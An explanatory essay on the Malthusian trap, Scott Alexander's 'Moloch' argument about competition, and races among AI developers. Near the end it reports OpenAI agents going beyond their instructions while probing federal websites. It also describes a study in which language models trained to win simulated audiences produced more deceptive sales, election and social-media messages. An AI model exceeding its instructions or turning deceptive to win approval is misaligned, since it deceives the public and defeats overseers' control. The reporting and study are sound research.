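# The Malthusian trap as a model of competition and of AI futures

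## How population growth can return wages to subsistence

In a Malthusian trap, productivity gains eventually increase the population rather than income per person. Suppose farmers in a valley have no land left to clear, and a better plough doubles the grain each field yields. Every family eats better, more children survive, and couples marry younger. Some generations later, far more people live off the same fields, so each family works a smaller plot and the average family eats about as well as its ancestors did before the new plough.

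The idea is named after Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman who published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. In his example, seven and a half or eight million people share the food that used to feed seven million. More labourers compete for work, wages fall, food prices rise, and raising a family becomes so hard that the population stops growing. Cheap labour then encourages farmers to cultivate new land and manure their existing fields, until families are comfortable enough to have more children.

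The essayist Scott Alexander has since applied the idea to competition in general, and others have asked whether AI workers (AI systems doing jobs that would otherwise pay a person) would drive wages down to the cost of running the AI. Malthus's mechanism is narrower. It depends on births, deaths and a limited stock of land, and it would work even if people were identical and never tried to outdo one another.

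The economist David Ricardo gave the theory its classical form in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). He distinguished the market price of labour, the wage that employers actually pay, from its natural price, the wage at which labourers keep up their numbers "without either increase or diminution". When the market wage is above the natural price, labourers raise large families, their number grows and the wage falls back. When it is below, poverty reduces their number until labour is scarce enough for the wage to recover. The German socialist Ferdinand Lassalle later turned this into the "iron law of wages". In *Socialist View of the Results of the Free Market Economy*, an extract from an open letter of 1863, he argued that supply and demand hold workers near subsistence and that any gain from higher productivity is temporary. Ricardo's own account was less rigid,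 since he allowed that the natural wage differs between countries and that in an improving society the market wage may stay above it "for an indefinite period".

### The three assumptions

The economic historian Gregory Clark (2006) gives the modern restatement in *A Farewell to Alms*, a draft of the book he published in 2007. Clark starts by noting that a woman can bear twelve or more children. By his rough figures for world population, however, an average of only 2.005 per woman survived to adulthood before 1800, so something kept births and deaths almost equal for a very long time.

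*The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, a draft chapter of the same book, derives that balance from three assumptions:

1. The birth rate rises with material income.
2. The death rate falls as material income rises.
3. Material income per person falls as population grows.

When a population is small for its land, income per person is high, so births exceed deaths and the population grows. This growth lowers income per person, which lowers the birth rate and raises the death rate until the two are equal and growth stops. When a population is too large for its land, income per person is low, so deaths exceed births and the population shrinks. The survivors then have more land each, and their income rises until births equal deaths. Both paths lead to the same income, which Clark calls the subsistence income.

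The model works without the first assumption. In his full draft, Clark makes the birth rate independent of income, so that only deaths adjust, and he notes that this does not change the model's essential character. The mechanism needs population growth, births minus deaths, to rise with income, whether through more births or fewer deaths.

### What sets the subsistence income

Technology does not enter into the definition of subsistence income at all. The economist Karl Whelan (2021), in *The Malthusian Model*, shows this with a little algebra. Let the birth rate be a constant b and the death rate be d₀ − d₁Y, where Y is income per person. Population growth is then b − d₀ + d₁Y, which is zero when

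Y* = (d₀ − b) / d₁

The right-hand side has no term for land, tools or wages. In an invented example, there are 30 births per thousand people each year, and deaths per thousand are 50 minus 2 for every unit of income, so the population is stable at an income of 10. A better plough changes none of these three numbers, so in the long run it can change only how many people live at an income of 10.

Subsistence income here means the income at which population is stable, and it can be well above starvation level. *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* gives the example of England, where the population was stable in both 1400 and 1650, so income was at subsistence both times. But an unskilled farm labourer's daily wage bought about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and nine in 1650. Two pounds a day is enough to keep a labourer fit for work. A society where people marry late and have few children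 can have a comfortable subsistence income. Ricardo made a similar point when he wrote that an English labourer would think a wage too low to support a family if it bought only potatoes and a mud cabin. He hoped that labourers everywhere would acquire a taste for comforts, because he knew of no better safeguard against overpopulation.

### The wage equation

The argument depends most on the third assumption, which is based on diminishing returns. When one input is fixed, each extra worker adds less to output than the one before. Clark's chapter illustrates this with a farmer who has fifty acres. Working alone, he does best by grazing cattle or sheep. A second worker makes it possible to keep milk cows. With more labour the family can plough and sow grain, and with still more it can garden the land intensively, hoeing weeds by hand and saving all the manure. Total output rises at each step,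 but output per worker falls.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin*, a study of English productivity from 1250 to 1870, put the relation into one line:

w = (1 − α) · A · (Z/L)^α

Here w is the real wage, or what a day's pay will buy, L is the number of workers, and Z is the fixed amount of land. A is productivity, or how much given amounts of land and labour yield. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how much land matters in production. If the number of workers rises by 1%, the wage falls by about α%. The equation assumes that employers compete for workers and so pay each one what the last worker hired adds to output. Bouscasse and colleagues admit this is a strong assumption for medieval England, though a constant shortfall in pay would not affect the argument.

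If α = 0.5 and productivity A doubles, the wage doubles at once for the same number of workers. The wage is now above subsistence, so the population grows. When the number of workers has doubled, the wage is only 41% above its original level, and when it has tripled, 15%. When L has quadrupled, (Z/L)^0.5 is half its old value, which cancels the doubling of A and returns the wage to where it began. Total output has quadrupled. Rent, which is a constant share of output in this model, has quadrupled too, so only the landowners keep a lasting gain, much as Ricardo expected.

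Land has to matter for this to happen, but it need not matter much. If α were 0.25, each new worker would lower the wage less. The population would then have to grow sixteenfold instead of fourfold to cancel the same doubling of productivity, but the wage would still return to subsistence.

### Why plague raises wages and hygiene lowers them

Technology cannot change the long-run wage in this model, but birth and death rates can. Their effect can look perverse, because lower mortality reduces the wage. In the invented society with 30 births per thousand, if better sanitation removes 4 deaths per thousand at every level of income, the population grows and income falls until growth stops, with income down from 10 to 8. People do not live longer either, because life expectancy at birth in a stable population is the inverse of the birth rate, which is still 30 per thousand, so life expectancy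 stays at about 33 years. If births do respond to income, poorer couples have fewer children and life expectancy rises somewhat.

Clark concludes that war, disorder and bad sanitation raised living standards before 1800, while peace, public health and relief for failed harvests lowered them. This claim covers only the material income of the living. It leaves out fear, grief and what the dead lost, so it does not show that plague made anyone's life better on the whole.

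A single epidemic and a permanent rise in disease also affect wages differently. With α = 0.5, an epidemic that kills half the workers raises the wage by 41%, but birth and death rates at each income then return to what they were, and the gain fades as the population recovers. A disease raises the subsistence income itself only if it keeps returning, so that the death rate at each income stays higher year after year.

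This reasoning does not require a labour market, or even human beings. Clark applies the same three assumptions to animals, with habitat quality in place of technology. He cites a forty-year study of wildebeest in which undernutrition was the main cause of death in 75% of cases.

### How fast wages return

The three assumptions do not determine whether wages return to subsistence within a generation or over a thousand years. To work that out, the model also needs to specify how much faster the population grows when income is above subsistence. We can assume that the population grows at the rate ψ · ln(w/w*), where w is the wage, w* is the subsistence wage, and ψ measures how strongly population growth responds to income. This rate is zero when the wage is at subsistence, positive above it and negative below.

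Taking logarithms of the wage equation shows that the growth rate of the wage equals the growth rate of productivity, g, minus α times the growth rate of the population. Write x for ln(w/w*), the gap between the wage and subsistence. Then

dx/dt = g − αψx

If productivity is constant, g is zero and the gap shrinks in proportion to its own size: x(t) = x(0) · e^(−αψt). Half of it has gone when e^(−αψt) = 1/2, which gives

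half-life = ln 2 / (αψ)

If productivity grows steadily, the gap does not close. It settles where the two terms on the right cancel, at x = g/(αψ), so that

w = w* · exp(g/(αψ))

For example, if α = 0.5 and ψ = 0.01 per year, a wage of twice subsistence makes the population grow by about 0.7% a year, and the half-life is 139 years. Productivity growth of 0.1% a year would hold wages 22% above subsistence for as long as it lasted, and growth of 1% a year would hold them at more than seven times subsistence. Clark puts the typical rate before 1800 well below 0.1%, and he attributes the whole trap to this slow growth.

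Bouscasse and colleagues derive close counterparts of both formulas from a model that includes capital and uses ten-year steps. Their steady-state log wage is µ/(αγ) plus a constant, where µ is productivity growth and γ corresponds to ψ. Their half-life, in decades, is log 0.5 / log(1 − αγ/(1 − β)), where β measures the importance of capital. Without capital, and with a weak population response, this is almost exactly ln 2/(αγ). They estimate a half-life of more than a century for pre-industrial England.

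The steady-growth formula corrects the crude version of the iron law. A single invention, however large, does not raise wages permanently, but a stream of inventions holds the wage at a stable level above subsistence because the population is always catching up with the last one. Births exceed deaths throughout, and the population grows at the rate g/α. Ricardo described an early form of this idea, an improving society in which a constant increase of capital keeps the demand for labour ahead of the supply.

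The formula also fails when it requires a population to grow faster than humans can reproduce. Ricardo repeats an estimate that under favourable circumstances a population might double in twenty-five years, which is about 2.8% a year. With α = 0.5, productivity growth above 1.4% a year would require even faster population growth to keep wages from rising, so wages would rise indefinitely.

### The three conditions

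The trap therefore needs a fixed factor, a population that responds to income, and productivity growth that is slow relative to that response. Without a fixed factor, α is zero and extra workers do not lower the wage. If population does not respond to income, ψ is zero and workers keep whatever they gain. Either change breaks the mechanism, and a partial change weakens it. In the illustration above, halving α doubles the half-life and raises the wage that 0.1% growth can sustain from 22% to 49% above subsistence.

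The third condition compares how fast technology improves with how fast population responds to wages. In a human population with ψ = 0.01, technological growth of 1% a year holds wages at seven times subsistence. If the response were a hundred times stronger, the same growth would hold wages only 2% above subsistence. The argument about AI workers therefore depends heavily on how quickly their owners could make more of them.

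## What the records of pre-industrial economies show

### Wages before 1800

England has the best wage records of any pre-industrial economy, because its stable institutions and early markets left many documents. Clark used them to work out what a labourer's daily wage could buy in each decade from 1209. In 39 of the 60 decades between 1200 and 1800, farm workers earned more in real terms than they did in 1800, and they earned most between 1400 and 1549.

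A flat wage trend proves little, since wages would also have stayed flat if technology had stood still. The halving of farm labourers' wages between 1400 and 1650 is harder to reconcile with the model, because population was stable in both years and so both wages must count as subsistence. But if every wage at which population is stable counts as subsistence, no wage could ever contradict the model. Defending it therefore requires separate evidence that births or deaths at a given income had changed. Plague provides that evidence for 1400, since it kept returning to England for a century after 1348, and recurring disease raises the subsistence income in the model.

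Clark reports that in 2001–02 a building labourer in Malawi could buy about 40% as much food as an English labourer could in 1800, yet Malawi's population was growing by 2.4% a year. Vaccines, antibiotics and public health measures had cut deaths among very poor people, so the income at which population would stop growing was far lower than in pre-industrial England.

Clark also compares wages across almost four thousand years. A farm worker's daily wage bought about 15 pounds of wheat in Babylonia between 1800 and 1600 BC and 11 pounds in England at the end of the eighteenth century. A labourer in Kyoto in the 1790s earned the equivalent of 4.5 pounds. Foragers have no wages, so Clark compares their food and height instead. Members of poor English families in 1787–96 ate about 1,500 kilocalories a day, while the median for a dozen or so modern foraging and simple farming societies was 2,340.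 Men in such societies had a median height of 165 cm, compared with averages of about 167 cm in Europe and 162 cm in Asia around 1800. He concludes that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person of 100,000 BC.

The comparison with foragers is the weakest part of this evidence. The English food figures come mainly from farm labourers, who made up only about 40% of the population, and their families. The foragers are twentieth-century groups used as proxies for people who lived many thousands of years earlier, and their diets ranged from 1,452 to 3,827 kilocalories a day. The figures make a large rise in labourers' living standards hard to believe, but they cannot show that living standards stayed level for a hundred thousand years.

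Other economic historians criticized the book on these grounds. Persson (2008), in *The Malthus delusion*, called Clark's Malthusianism "at times more evangelical than empirical and analytical". Allen (2008), in *A Review of Gregory Clark's A Farewell to Alms*, examined six of the book's claims, including that of unchanging living standards, and found the evidence for all six questionable.

One of the six is the thesis Clark calls "survival of the richest". The richest men in pre-industrial England left twice as many surviving children as the poorest, and many of those children had to take humbler occupations than their fathers. Clark suggests that they spread middle-class values through English society, through culture and perhaps genes, and so prepared the way for the Industrial Revolution. This is a claim about selection, the process by which types that reproduce more become a larger share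 of the population. The Malthusian model does not depend on this claim, and Clark calls his explanation of why the process went further in England than elsewhere "just a speculation".

### Denser but not richer

The effect of technology is hard to isolate in the history of one country, because other things changed along with it. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) therefore compares many countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. If the model is right, places with better technology or better soil should have had denser populations but no higher income per person.

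A simple comparison of technology and population density would mislead, because a large population may itself produce more inventions. To find differences in technology that the population of 1500 could not have caused, Ashraf and Galor used the number of years since each region took up farming. They argued that an early start gave a society more time to develop writing, metalworking and cities. As a further check, they predicted the date of farming from the number of wild plant and animal species in each region that prehistoric people could have domesticated. Those species affected when farming began, but should have had no other influence on population density thousands of years later.

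Across 147 countries, a 1% longer history of farming was associated with 1.09% higher population density in 1500, and 1% better land with 0.58% higher density. The check with wild species, possible for 96 countries, gave an estimate of 2.08% for the effect of farming history. Income estimates for 1500 exist for only 31 countries. In those countries, a 1% longer history of farming was associated with 1.34% higher density and 0.16% higher income, and the income effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results for the years 1 and 1000 followed the same pattern.

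This is good evidence that technology raised population far more than income, but weaker evidence that it didn't raise income at all. With so few countries, the margin of error for 1500 is wide: a society that had farmed twice as long as another could have been anywhere from about 7% poorer to 34% richer.

The income figures are also in dispute. Ashraf and Galor's study, the best-known international test of the model, takes them from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Persson criticizes Clark, the model's best-known defender, for dismissing Maddison's estimates because they contradict the logic of the Malthusian economy. Ashraf and Galor worried instead that Maddison might have filled gaps in the record by assuming that Malthus was right. Maddison denied doing so. When they gave more weight to the better-documented countries, the effects on income stayed much smaller than those on population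 density, although the income effect for the year 1000 became marginally significant.

### What the Black Death reveals about productivity

The study of England by Bouscasse and colleagues is the most informative source on how large gains were and how quickly population absorbed them, because it follows one economy from 1250 to 1870. A comparison of countries at three dates cannot show either.

Plagues, especially the Black Death of 1348, halved England's population between 1300 and 1450. Real daily wages rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If English workers had become more productive in the meantime, the same number of them would have earned more in 1630 than in 1300.

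To turn this observation into an estimate, Bouscasse and colleagues had to know how much an extra worker lowered the wage. They compared 1340 with 1360, assuming that the plague outweighed everything else that affected wages and population over that period. They avoided the 1350s because lords were trying to hold wages down, and a statute of 1351 had capped pay at its pre-plague level. The comparison implies that wages rose by about 0.7% for each 1% fall in population. After allowing for capital, they count any change in wages that population cannot explain as a change in productivity.

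By this measure, productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600. It then grew by 2% a decade until 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. The date when growth began is uncertain by some decades. In the simplest version of the model, there is a 73% chance that it began before 1680.

In Clark's productivity series, England was no more productive in the middle of the nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity was 95% higher in 1850 than in 1500. They traced part of the disagreement to an error in the 2010 version of Clark's series that created a false drop of about 22% between 1540 and 1550. If competition gradually made employers pay workers closer to the value of what they produced, Bouscasse and colleagues' method would wrongly count the change as productivity growth, but they think this happened too slowly to matter much.

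The finding of zero growth changes the usual explanation of English stagnation, because before 1600 there was little or no progress for population growth to cancel. England was poor in 1600 mainly because it had improved so little in three and a half centuries. Wages did fall whenever the number of workers rose, which is strong evidence for diminishing returns, and this Malthusian mechanism explains why the survivors' gains after the plague did not last.

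### How strongly population responded to income

Economists usually split the population response, ψ, into two parts. When wages are low, births fall (the "preventive check"), for instance because couples marry later, and deaths rise (the "positive check"). *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany between 1730 and 1870, uses this split.

In England the combined response was weak. Bouscasse and colleagues report that a doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, or a ψ of roughly 0.004 to 0.009 a year. With α = 0.5, the half-life formula gives 320 years for the weaker response and 160 for the stronger one. Even on the faster estimate, wages that were double the subsistence level in 1300 could be expected to still be about 40% above it in 1460.

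Their own half-lives are 356 and 115 years. The range is wider partly because their lower coefficient implies an increase of about 2 percentage points per doubling, rather than the 3 in their summary. They also include capital, which makes the wage more sensitive to population than α = 0.5 would suggest and so shortens the half-life. Earlier estimates for England from 1540 onwards differ just as much. Lee and Anderson (2002) found a half-life of 107 years, and Crafts and Mills (2009) found 431.

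Much of the gap between 356 and 115 years comes from disagreement over how many days a year people worked. The longer estimate assumes that the number never changed, so yearly income rose and fell with the daily wage. The shorter one uses a series by the economic historians Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, in which people worked far fewer days after the Black Death and far more from the seventeenth century on. In that series, yearly income rose by 70% between 1270 and 1440, much less than the 161% rise in the daily wage, so the same population figures imply that population responded more strongly to income.

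The margin of error for the response includes zero if working days are held constant but excludes it if they vary, and a response of zero would mean that wages had no tendency to return to subsistence. Other historians have found only modest changes in working days, so this study's evidence for a Malthusian pull on English wages depends on a contested series. One point in favour of the series is that the version with variable days, given the actual course of wages and working days, predicts most of the growth in England's population from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860.

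A weak response of population growth to wages also lets slow progress support fairly high wages. In the steady-growth formula with α = 0.5, productivity growth of 2% a decade eventually holds wages at 1.6 times subsistence if the response is 6 points per doubling of wages, and at 2.5 times if it is 3 points. World population figures suggest that productivity grew 0.4% a decade from 1200 to 1500, which would hold wages only 10% to 20% above subsistence.

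Historians have often cited ancient Rome, Song China and the Dutch golden age against Malthus, because incomes there seem to have stayed high for generations. Bouscasse and colleagues reply that such episodes are to be expected if population responds only weakly to income. In the version of their model where days worked vary, productivity growth of 3% a decade doubles the wage in the long run, and growth of 6% quadruples it. After growth stops, wages take centuries to fall back. The reply is sound, but it makes the model less useful for explaining any particular century. If half of a departure from subsistence remains after more than a hundred years, several generations can live well above or below subsistence without contradicting the theory.

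### Grain and diamonds

The economist Lemin Wu has a different explanation for both these rich societies and stagnation. He starts from the distinction between goods that keep people alive and goods that do not. *Subsistence economies and surplus economies* (2013), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes an early summary of the argument, in which a dollar's worth of diamonds adds less to survival and reproduction than a dollar's worth of grain.

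Suppose a society's population is stable when each person has ten sacks of grain a year. If farmers learn to grow twice as much, the population rises until each person again has ten sacks. If jewellers learn to make twice as many rings, no additional children survive, so the population stays the same and people keep the extra rings. Population growth therefore limits the amount per person only of goods that affect births and deaths. If luxury production had improved faster than food production, living standards would have risen long before 1800, even if every Malthusian assumption held.

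The distinction matters because ordinary people could afford more than bread, so there was room for other goods to multiply. Clark reports that English farm workers in the 1790s spent a quarter of their budget on things other than food, and about 40% of their food budget on meat, dairy products, beer, sugar and other expensive items.

Wu (2015) argues in *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?* that selection among whole societies, through biased migration, kept luxuries from outpacing food for thousands of years. A society that puts its effort into food supports more people than one that puts it into luxuries, and people who move take their habits and techniques with them. Wu proves that a very small bias in migration can hold back a strong tendency to grow. The proof shows that this mechanism could have worked but doesn't establish that it did.

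The two accounts differ on Rome. Wu argues, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *By the way, Lemin Wu remains highly undervalued* (2015), that the Romans were rich because courts and markets helped industry more than agriculture. The adoption of farming and the later spread of the potato in Ireland helped agriculture more, and left people poorer. If Wu is right, Roman incomes should have stayed high for as long as the courts and markets worked. If the cause was temporary productivity growth, incomes should have begun to fall once growth stopped, even if the courts and markets still worked. Income records good enough to show which happened would be a fairer test of the Malthusian account than the flat long-run average, which both accounts predict.

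### How England escaped

English productivity began to grow around 1600, but workers did not escape the Malthusian trap at once. Between 1730 and 1800, real wages fell slightly even though productivity was rising. Friedrich Engels blamed capitalists for keeping the gains of early industry, while Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the fall to population growth, which pushed wages down about as fast as new methods pushed them up. Allen, a critic of Clark, reached a similar conclusion in 2009 using different data and a more complex model, and wrote that the period "looks like Malthus' dismal science come true".

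Coal then made land less important. In 1560 most of the energy used in England and Wales came from draught animals, human muscle and firewood, all of which need fields or forests. Coal supplied about a tenth. By 1850 it supplied 92% of a total 28 times as large. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that α, the weight of land in production, fell from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 in 1860.

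Faster growth and a smaller role for land strengthened each other, because the steady-growth formula divides the rate of growth by α. In the version with variable working days, α falls from 0.49 to 0.22. Productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually raise wages to four times what they would be without growth if α were 0.49, and to eighteen times if it were 0.22. Wages took time to catch up, and in 1860 workers still earned less than a fifth of the level towards which wages were heading.

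Emigration can relieve the same pressure. At any given income, it slows population growth, much as fewer births would, and leaves fewer people competing for land or work at home.

In the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries, richer people began to have fewer children instead of more, which removed the population response on which the trap depends. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest that this happened because education had become more valuable, so parents spent more on each child, and because women had gained bargaining power within marriage.

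Economic historians disagree about whether the escape needed this last change. Clark considers it central, arguing that falling fertility let the gains of the Industrial Revolution raise incomes instead of producing "an endless supply of impoverished people". Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that wages would have risen eighteenfold in the long run even if population had continued to respond to income as it did in 1860, provided that productivity kept growing by 6% a decade.

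## How competition can eliminate values it does not reward

Wu explains stagnation through selection, since societies that put their effort into food outgrew those that made luxuries. In his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander argues much more broadly that hard enough competition destroys everything people value that doesn't help them compete. He uses the name Moloch for bad incentives that nobody chose, taking it from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. The original Moloch was an ancient god to whom parents sacrificed children.

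### The rats who stopped making art

Alexander imagines a few rats arriving on an island with so much food that they have time to rest and make art. Each has a dozen children, and soon the island holds ten thousand rats, the most it can feed. From then on, some of every generation must die. One sect gives up art and spends the time looking for food. Slightly fewer of its members die, so its share of the population grows until no rat makes art. Any sect that tries to revive art dies out within a few generations.

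The Malthusian model explains why these rats are hungry but not why they stop making art, since its conclusion holds even if all the rats are identical. To explain the loss of art, Alexander must also assume that making art leaves a rat with fewer surviving offspring and that offspring take after their parents.

Suppose 99% of the rats make art and leave 5% fewer surviving offspring than the rest. The ratio of art-makers to others starts at 99 to 1 and shrinks by 5% each generation, so after t generations it is 99 × 0.95^t. The two groups are equal when

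t = ln 99 / (−ln 0.95) ≈ 90

After 180 generations only 1% of the rats make art, and after about 270 an island of ten thousand rats would have one artist left on average. If making art reduced a rat's offspring by only 1%, the share of artists would take about 460 generations to fall from 99% to half, instead of 90, but the outcome would be the same.

Nothing in this calculation depends on food or income. The same selection would occur in a growing population, but it wouldn't necessarily eliminate art. If the other rats increased by 10% a generation, the art-makers would increase by 4.5%, so there would be more artists every generation even as their share of the population shrank. Their number falls only when something limits the total population, and Alexander takes that limit from Malthus.

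The result also depends heavily on inheritance. If 2% of the children of rats who make no art took it up, the decline would stop with art-makers at 40% of the population (2% divided by art's 5% reproductive disadvantage). If more than 5% did so, art would spread to the whole island. Alexander gives the human example of the Quiverfull movement, Christians who aim for very large families. Its members calculate that with eight children per couple they could grow from 2% of the population to half in three generations, but they admit that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. Selection has much less effect on values that people can learn from someone other than their parents.

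### From rats to rivals

Alexander describes fourteen situations that he calls multipolar traps and finds the same principle in each. Competitors who can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value will do so, and those who refuse lose out. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody has an advantage any more and all are worse off.

Several of them involve no reproduction. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but they both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. Alexander's fish farm story, which the blog Nintil retells in a reply to the essay, extends the problem to a thousand players. Each farm on a lake would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's pollution costs every farm $1 a month, so nobody makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the owners install one, each earns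 $700. An owner who then removes his filter earns $999, because his own pollution costs him only $1, and the others soon copy him.

The farm owners are a fixed set of rivals who cannot enforce an agreement. The story involves no reproduction, and it would work even if no farm ever went bankrupt. An enforceable contract would solve the owners' problem at once, while the rats would have to control one another's breeding indefinitely. The number of rivals also matters. An owner of more than 300 of the farms would install filters without any agreement, because each filter would save him more than it cost.

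Some early readers doubted that the essay described a single problem. In the comments on Armstrong's *Moloch* (2014), one reader said it mixed several problems, including externalities, which are costs that fall on outsiders. Another pointed out that the economist Robert Frank had already described a "positional arms race", in which rivals' investments cancel out. Armstrong replied that the idea was more general than externalities. It is, but it groups together Malthusian population growth, selection and failed bargains, which can all leave everyone worse off but need different remedies.

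### What holds the process back

Alexander names four things that have so far kept competition from destroying everything else:

- **Spare resources.** A dead whale that sinks to the sea floor feeds its finders lavishly until they multiply. In a period of plenty like the present, people can afford art and philosophy without being driven out by those who do without them.
- **Physical limits.** A slave-owner who never let his slaves eat or sleep would get less work out of them, and a mother can have only one baby every nine months or so.
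- **Competition that serves human values.** A coffee plantation must please its customers and attract workers, so it can't sacrifice quality or wages too far.
- **Coordination.** Governments, schools and guilds can make agreements and punish those who break them.

He thinks technology will weaken every restraint on competition except coordination. Drugs and machines overcome the limits of the body, people who can copy minds can increase the population until it uses up any surplus, and a plantation with robots no longer needs workers. Coordination might improve, but he doubts that it will be enough. He hopes for a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is powerful enough to suppress all competition. He also describes a trade-off between failed coordination and tyranny, and his remedy is at the tyranny end, because everything would depend on that one AI having the right values.

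In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says real competition is far less intense than the argument requires. He contrasts it with perfect competition, in which many sellers offer identical goods, buyers are fully informed, and newcomers enter freely, so prices fall to the cost of production. Few markets meet these conditions. Most employers pay more than the minimum wage, most countries spend a moderate share of their income on defence, and most people in Malthusian conditions still had lives outside work.

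The list makes it hard to believe that every possible sacrifice must be made, but it doesn't explain why the sacrifices stop where they do. Alexander worries that a plantation might use a pesticide that sickens customers without their knowing. Mowshowitz answers that poison does not keep turning up in coffee, but one reason is food-safety law, which is a form of coordination. Armstrong suggested that journalists could expose such a plantation. A commenter replied that the American food industry had won laws against filming how it treats animals, which is an example of rivals coordinating to keep a trap in place.

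Mowshowitz accepts that none of his counterexamples would help against an extremely powerful optimizer such as a superhuman AI. He and Alexander therefore disagree mainly about how close present-day competition is to the extreme case.

Nintil disputes a different premise, that people are completely selfish, and suggests that assuming they are 95% selfish might be enough to solve such dilemmas. In the fish farm example, a filter leaves its owner $299 a month worse off and the other owners $999 better off in total. An owner who values a dollar of someone else's profit at five cents counts their gain as about $50, so he still refuses to use the filter. He would agree only if he valued that dollar at about 30 cents or more. Mild concern for others therefore solves only the dilemmas in which a person loses little by cooperating compared with what others gain.

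Nintil's stronger argument is that most real dilemmas recur, so people can reward cooperation and punish cheating. If the other owners responded to a missing filter by removing their own, the cheater would gain $299 for one month and lose $700 in every month after that. The threat works only if the owners notice cheating and are willing to sacrifice their own profits to punish it, which is easier to imagine with five farms than with a thousand. Nintil adds that people, unlike evolution, can foresee a disaster and change the rules.

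Kindness or foresight will not protect the rats if it leads them to have fewer offspring, because selection would then remove it as it removed art. Nintil suggests that the rats could agree to limit their consumption and punish those who cheat. That might work, but Alexander already lists it as his fourth restraint.

Alexander later questioned whether harder competition always produces stronger competitors. In *Studies On Slack* (2020), he imagines animals that could evolve eyes only in three steps. Each step raises the food they need by 1%, and the eye is useless until all three are complete. In perfectly intense competition, animals with only part of an eye die out, so eyes never evolve. Where chance plays a larger part in survival, some lineages last long enough to complete the eye, and their descendants outcompete the other animals. He calls this freedom from immediate pressure "slack",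 a term he credits to Mowshowitz.

No animal can give itself slack, since it would lose to rivals that kept competing. Something outside the competition has to provide it. In one of Alexander's examples, a university competes with other universities for a reputation built on great discoveries, so it protects its researchers from having to publish every year. Such slack protects only activities that eventually benefit whoever provides it. It would protect the rats' art only if art led to something useful, such as better tools, rather than just being beautiful.

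### The race among AI developers

People who worry about AI often describe its developers as caught in a multipolar trap. Suppose two companies each need three months to test a new model for dangerous behaviour. If both run the tests, neither gains on the other. If only one does, its rival has three months to win customers and investment. If both skip the tests, again neither gains, but the public is using two untested models. The companies do not reproduce, so this is a bargaining failure like that of the fish farms.

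Whether competition leads developers to skip safety testing depends on who would bear the harm from an accident. If an unsafe model would hurt its own developer more than a three-month lead would help, testing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Developers are most tempted to skip testing when most of the harm would fall on outsiders, or when they think an accident is unlikely.

Developers have openly made their caution depend on that of their rivals. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One argument for such a clause is that one company's restraint may protect nobody once the same danger is available elsewhere. But if every developer adopts a clause like this, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all.

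A leading developer also held back in 2026. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September, its second halt in three months. OpenAI had just disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. On 28 September it also delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted by Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

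A company in perfect competition could not have paused, so the pause supports Mowshowitz's view of how competition works in practice. But lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down at the time, so OpenAI may have had selfish reasons to stop. The pause is also little evidence of how long a developer could stop and remain competitive while its rivals continued.

OpenAI describes the situation much as Alexander would. In a company post summarized in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it said that the pause brought a competitive disadvantage and that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground. It proposed that all developers agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing them. The proposal did not settle where the thresholds should be or what would count as adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic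 governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that governments would have to change the incentives and help with monitoring.

This agreement is easier to reach than one among a thousand fish farmers, because there are few leading developers and they already talk to one another. By August 2026 they had signed a joint letter on "pacing" the technology, although according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), neither OpenAI nor its rival Anthropic was stopping. But they lack a way to enforce an agreement. The heads of both companies have called for a slowdown, but Condon reports that President Trump, after agreeing with China's president to share information on AI dangers, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. Countries thus face the same dilemma as the developers, with no government above them.

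### Training language models to win

Competition can also change how AI models behave if developers train them to win customers or votes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote competing messages. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated twenty people with different personal profiles, who each chose between the messages.

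El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred and discarded the rest. This is selection in the strict sense, applied to messages instead of rats. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. They then used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to check messages about 1,024 new items for false or misleading claims. Human reviewers agreed with its judgments in 54 of 60 sampled cases.

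The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
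| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

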